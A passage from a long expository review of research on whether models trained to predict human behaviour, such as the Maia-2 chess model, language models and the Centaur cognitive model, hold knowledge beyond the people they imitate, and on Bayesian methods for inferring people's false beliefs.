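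To find positions in which the rating clearly made a difference, the researchers ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess at each of its 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which the model predicted an inferior move at the lowest setting, switched to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and predicted that move at every setting above it. From these, they selected the 1,147,280 positions in which the move predicted at the lowest setting was a blunder. For each position, the board and the network stayed the same and only the rating changed.

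Next they chose 172 yes-or-no facts about a chess position that a simple program can check. Of these, 128 concern threats on single squares, such as whether the player has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others include whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once and whether the player can capture the enemy queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the move predicted at a low rating failed to deal with at least one of these facts, and the move predicted at a high rating dealt with it.

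Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect from Maia-2's internal activity whether each fact was true of a position. They trained a separate probe for each fact and rating after each of the network's two transformer blocks, for a total of 3,784. Each fact was true in half of its test positions, so guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 96%, and for a typical fact the standard deviation in accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

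The network might still have stored the information in different places at different ratings. To check, the researchers tested each probe on the network's activity at ratings the probe hadn't been trained on. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on average, and even probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest. So a low rating slightly changes how the network represents the board, but far too little to explain why it plays so much worse.

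### Getting the better move out

Finding the information doesn't show that the network could use it to choose a better move. Maia-2's output layer turns 1,024 numbers summarising the position and the ratings into a score for each move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. The new layer could therefore only reweight what the network had already computed.

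They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 facts that had enough suitable positions, always with the engine's best move as the target. They then tested each layer on new positions of the same kind. In a second experiment they kept the original output layer and changed the network's activity instead. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into thousands of simpler features, showed which features tracked a given fact, and the researchers amplified those. As a control, they amplified features chosen at random. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2's top choice was the best move:

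| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

(The first figure isn't zero because that row combines two rating settings, and Maia-2 had to blunder only at the lower of them.)

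The retrained layer might have succeeded simply by learning the right answers for the low-rated activity in its training data. So the researchers trained another set of layers only on the network's activity at the highest rating and applied them unchanged at the lower ones. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%, so layers trained to identify good moves from the network's "expert" activity could identify most of them from its "beginner" activity too.

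Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the new layers had become better at chess in general, by applying each one to positions where other facts mattered. In every rating band above 1200, the layers did worse on average than the original Maia-2. Each layer had learned little beyond how to deal with the kind of threat it was trained on.

This control rules out one explanation but also limits the result. Using the right layer requires knowing which fact matters in the position, and the researchers had sorted the positions by that fact in advance. Many beginners would also do better with a puzzle book that had a chapter called "Save the piece on e5", because the title gives away much of the answer. Noticing which of several threats matters is a large part of chess skill. The experiments show that the model in its beginner setting keeps enough information to find the best move once someone has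 identified the fact that matters, but not that it has already worked out the move.

The second experiment has a similar limit, since the researchers used the relevant fact to choose which features to amplify. But it shows that the original output layer responds to the information when the signal is stronger. Jiao and colleagues point out that the retraining result doesn't show where Maia-2 normally adjusts for weaker players, because the ratings enter the network earlier and the output layer never receives them directly. They think the evidence mainly supports the second explanation but doesn't show that it is the only one.

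### What the probes can and cannot establish

Threats and forks follow from the positions of the pieces, which are in the network's input. A probe might therefore compute whether there is a threat or fork itself from a record of those positions, even if the network doesn't use that fact. Linear probes can do only simple calculations, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Training the same probe on a network with random weights is a useful check. If the probe does nearly as well there, its success is weak evidence about what the network learned in training.

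Maia-2's design also makes some of the stability unsurprising. The first stage of the network processes the board without information about the players. The players' ratings enter only in the two later blocks, where they affect how the network combines features of the board. Each block adds its results to the existing representation instead of replacing it, so basic information about the pieces has a fairly direct path to the probes at every rating.

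More demanding knowledge does seem to depend on the rating. In the original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues trained probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines many considerations into a judgment of who is better. Before the blocks that take account of skill, the probes were necessarily just as accurate at every rating. After those blocks, accuracy was lower, but it rose with the rating. Tang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the network is adjusting for human imperfections. Probes for simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, showed no such effect.

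The two studies are consistent if a low rating leaves the simple facts in place but weakens the judgment built on them. The first explanation would then be partly right, for a kind of knowledge that the 172 facts don't cover. Those facts all describe the current position, not what will happen three moves later. Jiao and colleagues propose testing planning over several moves and long-term judgment next.

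Static facts, such as whether a knight is attacked, also don't clearly separate what the model knows from what the beginner knows. A beginner who leaves a knight undefended can usually see the attack once someone points it out, so the beginner, like the model, had the information and didn't act on it. We therefore can't conclude that Maia-2 at its lowest setting represents things the beginner doesn't know. Showing that would require facts that weak players can't recognise even when they look for them.

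The study uses only positions that Maia-2 solves at its highest rating setting, so the network as a whole was already known to be able to find these moves. The study tests how much of that ability remains in the network's activity when the rating is low. In earlier tests by Tang and colleagues, only about 22% of positions showed a clean switch from an inferior move to the best one as the rating rose. In many of the others, the rating makes no difference to whether Maia-2 is right. The study doesn't cover positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, which is where one would look for an error it shares with all the players it predicts.

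Finally, Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones. Someone in the data could usually find the best move, so the data resembles the town where 30% of drivers hear about the closure. Besides the player's move, Maia-2 had to predict who won the game and which moves were legal, and the researchers gave these tasks as much weight as predicting the human moves. Game results are recorded outcomes, like the drivers' U-turns at the barrier. The study therefore shows that a model can predict weak players' mistakes while keeping knowledge that other players or the results supplied, but not that predicting people taught the model anything beyond what people knew.

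### When the right answer is inside and the wrong one comes out

A network can also find a correct solution and still give a wrong answer without having been trained to imitate human mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela, which learns only from its own games. They worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not at the end. In some of these puzzles, Leela could have forced checkmate in two moves.

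The network still looked ahead normally in these puzzles. Probes could read the later moves of the winning line, and disrupting the connection that carried this information made the winning move less likely. But the late layers increasingly favored safe play. Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the final choice was a quiet move. When the researchers reduced the weight that the network put on guarding against threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had abandoned. They also found that Leela's training would have rewarded the winning move in these positions.

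So finding the right move inside a network doesn't by itself show that the network is predicting someone else's mistake. Leela wasn't predicting another player's moves, but used a heuristic that works in most games and fails in rare ones. The stronger reason to think that Maia-2's blunders are predictions of weak players' moves is that they disappear when the rating goes up.

Language models show similar gaps between their internal activity and their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a way to measure them. For each question, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and find the share of pairs in which some score puts the correct answer higher:

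$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a question has one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. If the model's output probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the wrong ones, $K = 0.5$. If a probe on the model's internal activity ranks it above all four, $K = 1$. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when an internal score does better, over many questions, than every score based on its output probabilities.

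They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone married or which label released a record. The internal score was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found something similar for addition problems in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They had a small version of Gemma add pairs of three-digit numbers and chose a set of problems of which it got about half wrong. Probes of the model's activity just before it answered could identify the first digit of the correct total more than 90% of the time, almost as accurately as they could identify the digit the model was about to give.

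Sun and colleagues considered whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the two numbers almost perfectly at an early layer, but couldn't read the correct total until much later layers. A probe that needed only the two numbers should have succeeded early. This is a better test than the chess study has for its static facts, but it isn't decisive, because the later layers may encode the same numbers in a form that is easier to add. The researchers' cautious interpretation is that the model contains partial, noisy information about the correct total, and the probe learns to clean it up.

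Some of this apparently hidden knowledge is easy to detect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a language model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe still ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

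The researchers then subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". The difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes", but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Ranking conclusions by this difference alone put the valid one higher 89% of the time. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to the model's internal activity. In a related model with 8 billion parameters, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the output scores did.

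The same question arises for Maia-2, because the figures in the table count only its top choice. At a low rating, the best move might already be Maia-2's close second choice in many positions. I would expect this wherever a fair number of weak players find the best move. Some of the knowledge that the new output layers recovered would then have been visible in Maia-2's original probabilities, without a probe.

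Villuri and colleagues also show how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. When they removed the premises from the input, the probe still ranked the valid conclusion higher 82% of the time, so it was relying partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. When the task was to follow an ant's moves around a grid, the small model couldn't keep track of the longer paths, and the probe found almost nothing there, which is reassuring about the method.

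Another problem is that a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly by detecting how hard the question is, without any information about the right answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activity and from the activity of other models reading the same question. Over all questions, the other models' activity usually worked about as well, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity worked modestly better for facts and no better for mathematics.

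The errors in these studies of language models are forgotten record labels, incorrect sums and a tendency to say yes, none of which is a misconception that most people share. Sandmann and colleagues mention earlier work that comes closer to testing one, in which a language model saw examples with false answers. The correct answer was readable at the model's middle layers before later layers replaced it with the kind of falsehood in the examples. However, the model had learned the correct answer from its ordinary training data.

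### Training on weak players alone

A model trained only on weak players would provide a much harder test. Zhang and colleagues found that such models could outplay everyone in their data, but playing better doesn't require knowledge that those players lacked. Researchers have yet to look for such knowledge inside one of these models.

Researchers would first need a kind of move that players rated below, say, 1100 almost never find, such as a sacrifice that forces checkmate four moves later. They could use an engine to find and remove the few training games in which someone played one. They would train the model only to predict moves, leaving out the game results and other extra tasks used to train Maia-2. They would then train a probe, or a new output layer, to recognise positions where such a sacrifice works, and test it on new positions.

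The probe learns from correct answers supplied by the engine, so it could be somewhat accurate even if the network had learned nothing about chess. To measure this, the same probe should also be trained on a network with random weights. A third network, trained on an equal number of games by players of all levels, would show how accurate a probe can be when the knowledge is available in the data. If the probe were nearly as accurate on the network trained on weak players as on the third network, learning to predict those players would have produced knowledge that none of them showed. If it were no more accurate than on the random network, the knowledge that Jiao and colleagues found in Maia-2 would more likely have come from the stronger players in its training data or from the results of the games.

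What the model knows may depend on the kind of mistake. When a beginner leaves a knight undefended, some opponents take it, and the next move in the record shows that the knight wasn't safe. Even a model trained only on beginners' games can learn from that. When both players overlook a forced checkmate, the game goes on, and nothing later in the record shows that there was a checkmate. This resembles the town where nobody hears about the closure. The experiment is still worth running because the checkmate, unlike the closure, follows from the rules of chess, which a model can learn from beginners' games. The data therefore contain the information needed to find the checkmate, even though no player did.

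## Why language models often predict people as too accurate

Maia-2 predicts blunders when its input specifies a weak player. General-purpose language models are often bad at predicting such mistakes. When asked what a person would do, they tend to give the right answer even where the person would get it wrong.

Researchers first worried about the opposite problem, that models would repeat human errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested the models of the time on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models repeated more falsehoods than smaller ones.

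By 2023, larger models no longer seemed to be less truthful than smaller ones. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) lists scores for Meta's LLaMA, which had learned only to predict text. The version with 65 billion parameters was truthful on 57% of the questions, and the version with 13 billion on 47%. The researchers then trained the larger version to follow a set of written principles, and it picked the true answer 69% of the time on a multiple-choice form of the test. That score isn't directly comparable with the other two.

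Developers now routinely add training of this kind, which rewards helpful and correct answers, after the text prediction stage. But a tendency to answer correctly makes a model worse at predicting someone who is wrong. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models simulate many different people estimating quantities that few people know. Some models, including GPT-4, gave these simulated people implausibly exact answers, which the researchers called "hyper-accuracy distortion".

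### Predicting which gamble people take

Choices between gambles allow a more precise test, because there is a simple standard of rational choice to compare them with. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs $x_i$, each multiplied by its probability $p_i$:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Many people would choose a certain \$40 over a 50% chance of \$100, even though the gamble has an expected value of \$50 and someone who maximises expected value would take it.

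Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems of this kind from a dataset called choices13k, which records how at least 15 people answered each one. They gave five language models the payoffs and probabilities and asked what a participant would choose. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

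| Source of the choices | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .57 | .46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .76 | .58 |
| Llama 3 70B | .80 | .62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | .93 | .64 |
| GPT-4o | .94 | .61 |
| People | .48 | – |

People follow expected value only loosely, but GPT-4o predicted that they would follow it almost perfectly. The results were similar when GPT-4o was asked what share of people would choose each gamble, or told to choose as if it were a participant.

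Most of the excess rationality came from the step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its answers correlated only .41 with expected value but still .60 with people's choices. These immediate answers looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities properly and ignoring them altogether.

One explanation is that a model works out which gamble is better and predicts that the person will choose it. This fits the fact that the effect is larger in more capable models and when models reason before answering.

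The models may instead have learned a false belief that people hold about each other. Psychologists have found that we expect others to choose more rationally than they do. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's predictions of other people's gambles were closer to expected value than their own choices were. Models could learn this assumption from text written by people, and editors also remove many mistakes before a text is published. If the models learned it this way, they have adopted a human error. This would count as sharing the error, because they were asked what people really choose and relied on a mistaken belief to answer.

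In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and people infer preferences from choices. In the original version, people saw 47 choices that someone had made between groups of candies, and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular candy. Choosing that candy over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of .97 with people's.

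This is weaker evidence for a shared error than it looks. People's rankings agreed almost perfectly with a mathematical model of rational inference that already allows the chooser to make random mistakes, so the rankings are sensible even if people often choose badly. A version with electric shocks instead of candies provides stronger evidence, because people's rankings departed further from the rational model. GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (.87) than to the best rational model's (.74), which suggests that it had learned some human habits of inference.

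The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose in the gambles. These predictions were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. So GPT-4o can predict worse choices than its own calculation would give, if only by answering more randomly, but it doesn't predict them for people unless something prompts it to.

Both explanations may be partly right. Separating them would require asking people to predict other people's choices in the same gambles, which Liu and colleagues didn't do. Where those predictions depart from expected value, a model that had learned the human belief should depart in the same direction, while a model that projects its own competence should still predict the option with the higher expected value.

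### Pupils who correct themselves too easily

Someone who takes the certain \$40 may dislike risk, which is a preference rather than a mistake. Wrong answers in school mathematics are more clearly mistakes. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tests whether language models can play a pupil who has a misconception, as developers of AI tutors would like them to.

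The model receives a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, with instructions to play that pupil and to believe the answer is correct. A teacher then comments on it. Take again the child who hasn't grasped borrowing and thinks that 52 − 38 is 26. The comment can be of three kinds:

- *targeted*, which addresses her actual misconception, for instance by explaining when to borrow from the tens;
- *misaligned*, which addresses a different misconception about the same topic;
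- *generic*, which only tells her that the answer is wrong and asks her to try again.

Do and colleagues argue that a faithful simulation should switch to the right answer after the targeted comment and seldom after the other two. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the simulated pupil switches after each kind of comment, the *selective flip score* is

$$SFS = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G).$$

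A pupil who corrects herself 80% of the time after targeted comments and 20% of the time after the others scores 0.6. One who always corrects herself scores 0. These are the results for four of the seven models on a set of arithmetic problems:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
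| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

A model that can solve the problem does so as soon as the teacher hints that something is wrong, whatever the hint is about, so its score can rise very little. Even if GPT-OSS had switched to the right answer after every targeted comment, it would have scored only 0.065. Of the seven models, those that most often found the right answer after a generic comment scored lowest.

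In one case, a pupil had answered 13 when asked to solve $|x+1| = -14$, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The teacher's misaligned comment warned against splitting up the expression between the bars. The simulated pupil (played by an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model) replied that an absolute value can never be negative. That is the right correction, but the teacher hadn't mentioned it.

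The stronger models could produce the faulty reasoning behind the pupils' misconceptions. When the researchers asked them to explain the wrong answer before the teacher commented, their explanations were mostly coherent and fitted the pupil's misconception. But they stopped using that reasoning once there was a reason to check the answer.

The test is somewhat harsh. The researchers didn't tell the models which misconception the pupil had, and a single wrong answer may fit several. They also defined what counted as a realistic response themselves, without measuring how real pupils respond. A real child might well find her mistake when told to try again, so a perfectly realistic simulation might not score very high.

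However, training can easily change this behaviour. Do and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on about 7,000 artificial replies in which the pupil changed their mind only in response to targeted comments, and its score on the arithmetic problems rose by 0.555. Models trained on one of the study's two sets of problems also improved on the other. The excess accuracy therefore looks more like a default that training can override than an inability to imitate someone who is wrong.

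### Before and after assistant training

If the tendency to predict people as too accurate comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, a model without that training should be better at imitating people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three *base models*, which had only learned to predict text, with *post-trained* versions of the same models.

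They used 59 questions about the economy from a survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center. In one task, which they call emulation, the model answered many times as an interviewed person, sometimes with a description such as "Republican", and the researchers counted up its answers. In the other, estimation, it directly stated what percentage of people would give each answer. The table shows the average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey:

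| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | .263 | .458 | .236 | .213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | .248 | .372 | .278 | .285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | .274 | .427 | .223 | .185 |

Assistant training made all three models much worse at playing people, but two of them got slightly better at describing people. The base models weren't good at playing people either. Assuming that all four answers to a question are equally common gives an error of .271, about the same as the base models' error. But on a second measure, which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale, the base models beat that assumption in 20 of 21 comparisons.

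The post-trained models failed because they gave nearly the same answers every time, even at a high temperature of 1.5. They also overstated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans by a factor of roughly two, while the base models understated them, at about 70% of their real size.

Opinions about the economy can't be scored against correct answers, so this study doesn't measure excess accuracy. But being wrong is one way people differ, so a model that simulates everyone in much the same way will fail to represent most of the people who are wrong, along with those who merely disagree.

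Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a person, and that some of the variety gets lost on the way. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that assistant training just makes all output less varied. Either way, the good estimates show that the post-trained models still have information about how people differ. (The best estimates came from Claude Opus 4.6, with an error of .142, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the comparison on that model because the company doesn't release its base models.)

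Asking for an estimate instead of a role-play doesn't always fix excess accuracy, though. Liu and colleagues also asked models for the share of people who would choose each gamble, and the answers still followed expected value too closely. This is probably because a model can calculate which gamble is better, but not which opinion about the economy is correct.

### Training on ten million human choices

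A more direct remedy is to train a language model on what people did. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023) found that LLaMA's own predictions for choices13k were close to chance. Binz and Schulz then trained a simple linear layer to predict people's choices from LLaMA's internal activity, without changing the rest of the model. The result was slightly more accurate than a specialised psychological model, so the activity already contained enough information for a simple formula to predict human choices.

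Centaur applies the idea on a much larger scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on this text, computing the loss only on participants' responses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

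On participants who weren't in the training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person actually did (an average loss of 0.44 per response). The original Llama gave about 56% (0.58), and existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, gave about 57% (0.56). Centaur also beat Llama on experiments unlike those it had trained on, such as a test of logical reasoning. In *Centaur*, the study's preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Llama that had received other kinds of extra training, in following instructions, in reasoning or in a mix of skills that included role-play. None predicted people better than the original Llama.

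Training on human choices makes a language model much better at predicting people, mistakes included, but critics dispute what it learned. In most of the experiments, Centaur sees everything the participant has done so far. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in those earlier choices. When Xie and Zhu removed the task description, Centaur still beat the psychological models, but when they removed the earlier choices, it did worse than those models on some tasks. This fits a result in the preprint, where Centaur was only about as good as the specialised model when it had to predict each choice in choices13k separately.

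In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task's instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the psychological models on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. That may be true, but this test is not a fair way to show it. Centaur's input still included the choices of a real participant who was clearly not choosing J every time, so a good predictor should expect that person to ignore the order.

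Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a more serious weakness when they let Centaur produce whole sequences of choices on its own. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. Predicting that a player will repeat their last choice is right most of the time, but a player who always did that would never switch. Centaur predicted individual choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it adapted to the change less well, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it made far more mistakes than people do.

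In other tasks, Centaur performed far better than people do. Participants in memory experiments can repeat only a short list of digits, but Bowers (2025) tested Centaur with longer and longer lists and reported that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Centaur had trained on experiments of this type, but it seems to have learned how people perform on lists of the usual length without learning that their memory has a limit. Someone who knew about that limit would expect people to fail on 256 digits without having seen them try.

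### Shared errors look like good predictions

In all these experiments, a model scores well if it matches people, and it can do that by sharing their errors. A model whose own answer to 52 − 38 was 26 would simulate a pupil convincingly, at least until the teacher explained borrowing. A model can only predict people as too accurate where it can produce a better answer than they do. The simulated pupils' excess accuracy therefore shows that the models can do school arithmetic, which is explained correctly many times in their training data. It provides no evidence about misconceptions shared by nearly everyone who wrote the data, because the model's predictions of people would look excellent on those.

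Testing whether a model shares a human error requires asking it for the true answer. TruthfulQA does this, but only for misconceptions that someone has already corrected. Binz and colleagues gave a shortened version of it to Centaur, a Llama model trained on human choices, and Centaur scored higher than the original Llama. The two models scored about the same on other tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is the most direct evidence here on whether learning to predict people's mistakes makes a model share them, and it suggests that Centaur's training did not have that effect.

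But the participants were choosing slot machines and memorising digits, so their mistakes had little to do with the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA. For a closer test, researchers could give Centaur the gambles it trained on, ask which has the higher expected value instead of which one a participant would take, and see whether it does worse than the original Llama.

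## Inferring a person's false beliefs from their actions

Centaur predicts people's choices directly, and nothing in its design sets aside a place for what a participant believes. Some researchers have built models with such a place, a *belief model* that represents what a person thinks is true. A traffic model of this kind has a separate variable for what Dana thinks about the bridge, so it can store her mistake as hers. (A neural network may also learn to track false beliefs without such a variable, but here the designers put it in.)

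A model can't observe a person's beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from the person's actions. This is hard because actions also depend on what the person wants.

### Working backwards from an action

The computer model in the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues is an example of *Bayesian theory of mind*. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The model assumes that people plan more or less rationally, usually choosing the action that best serves their desires if their beliefs are true. Bayes' rule then runs the chain from world state to action in reverse:

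$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, w \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid w)\; P(b_0, d, w)$$

As before, $w$ is the world state, $o$ is what the person observes and $a$ is the action. The person starts with the belief $b_0$, holds the belief $b_1$ after the observation, and has the desire $d$. From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side give the probability that:

- someone with this belief and desire would act this way;
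- the observation would lead to this belief;
- the person would observe this, given how things are;
- this combination of starting belief, desire and world state would occur in the first place.

Suppose a restaurant is closed today, and a man crosses the road and tries the door. Before he did so, he was equally likely to want a meal or not, and equally likely to think the restaurant open or closed, so each of the four combinations had a probability of 25%. If he wants a meal and thinks the restaurant is open, he tries the door 90% of the time. Otherwise he does so 5% of the time, perhaps to ask for directions. Then

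$$P(\text{wants a meal, thinks it is open} \mid \text{tries the door}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.25 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86.$$

The model has inferred both a desire and a belief from one action. It also represents the closure in a separate variable, so it can identify the belief as false.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with human viewers on 73 animations of the student and the trucks, after excluding five in which the student's path made no rational sense. The model's estimates correlated with the viewers' judgments at .78 for the student's beliefs and .91 for his desires. For the simpler version in which the student always knows the truth, the correlations were −.02 and .72, so leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires. A rule based only on the direction the student walked did about as well as the full model on beliefs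 (.77) but worse on desires (.62).

In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for his favourite food cart, and had to work out where the three carts were. The full model's answers correlated .91 with theirs, compared with .63 for the version without false beliefs. So a belief model can also help an observer learn about the world. For example, when someone looks round a corner and turns back, the observer can infer something about what is there.

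These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match those of other observers. They can't show whether the inferences were correct, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are rational in situations where they aren't, and a model that matches human observers would then make the same mistake. GPT-4o may have done so when it predicted much more rational choices about gambles than people made.

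### Learning how someone thinks the controls work

People can also have false beliefs about what their own actions will do, like a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an algorithm for inferring such beliefs. It assumes that users who seem to act badly are acting almost optimally according to a wrong internal model of what their actions will do.

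Watching what happens after each action would reveal only how the controls really work, because what the user expected often didn't happen. The algorithm therefore learns from the user's choices:

1. Record the user's actions on several tasks with known goals. A reward $R$ expresses how good each outcome is for the goal.
2. Guess the user's internal model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the user gives to ending up in situation $s'$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$.
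3. Work out how good each action would look to someone who believed $T$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

4. Turn these values into predicted choices, with better-looking actions more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

5. Adjust $T$ to make the user's recorded actions as probable as possible.

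In step 3, $V(s)$ is roughly the value of the best action available in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In practice, the algorithm adjusts $Q$ and $T$ together, with a penalty whenever they don't fit the equation in step 3.

Step 5 minimises the same loss that trains an ordinary action predictor. But here the goals are fixed, so the model can account for a systematic mistake only by representing it in $T$.

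The algorithm needs several tasks because a single one has a trivial solution. If the user always heads for the same target, a belief that every key leads straight there would explain any action. This explanation fails when the same $T$ has to account for attempts to reach many different targets. Reddy and colleagues say that the algorithm could in principle learn without known goals, but that finding the right internal model is then usually too difficult.

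Once the algorithm has learned $T$, a computer can use it to help the user. When the user presses a key, the computer uses $T$ to compute where the user expected to go next and takes the action that actually leads there. This doesn't require knowing the user's final goal.

Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated users to whom they had assigned false beliefs. One user moved around a 7-by-7 grid with a wrong idea of which key did what. The algorithm recovered this user's beliefs more accurately when it saw attempts to reach more of the 49 squares. It was also more accurate when the user mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square. Another user steered a moving point, believing that the keys set its speed and that it had no inertia. The keys actually set its acceleration, so this user kept overshooting the target. From 1,000 attempts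 at each of 49 targets, the algorithm recovered both false beliefs and kept the correct parts of the user's model.

The researchers also used the grid to test methods for inferring goals. A standard method, which assumes that users know how the controls work, learned the wrong goals from the confused user. It learned the right ones when the researchers gave it the internal model that their algorithm had recovered. A method that learned the goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

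The researchers then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites served as the tasks with known goals. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. According to the algorithm, their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game with weaker forces. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with the computer's help. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less ($p < 0.0001$ for both). They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

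The study is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. The players' actual beliefs were unknown, unlike those of the simulated users, so the model couldn't be checked against them. The computer's help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would benefit anyone with slow reactions, even a player who knew how strong gravity was. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how the controls work but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. Telling the players the true strength of gravity might help to separate these explanations, since it should mainly improve the play of those who had it wrong.

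### Beliefs about things a person cannot see

Dana knows how her car works, but she is mistaken about a bridge she can't see from home. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) infer beliefs about hidden facts that change over time, such as the state of the bridge. They also infer the person's or animal's costs and rewards, which Reddy and colleagues assumed they knew.

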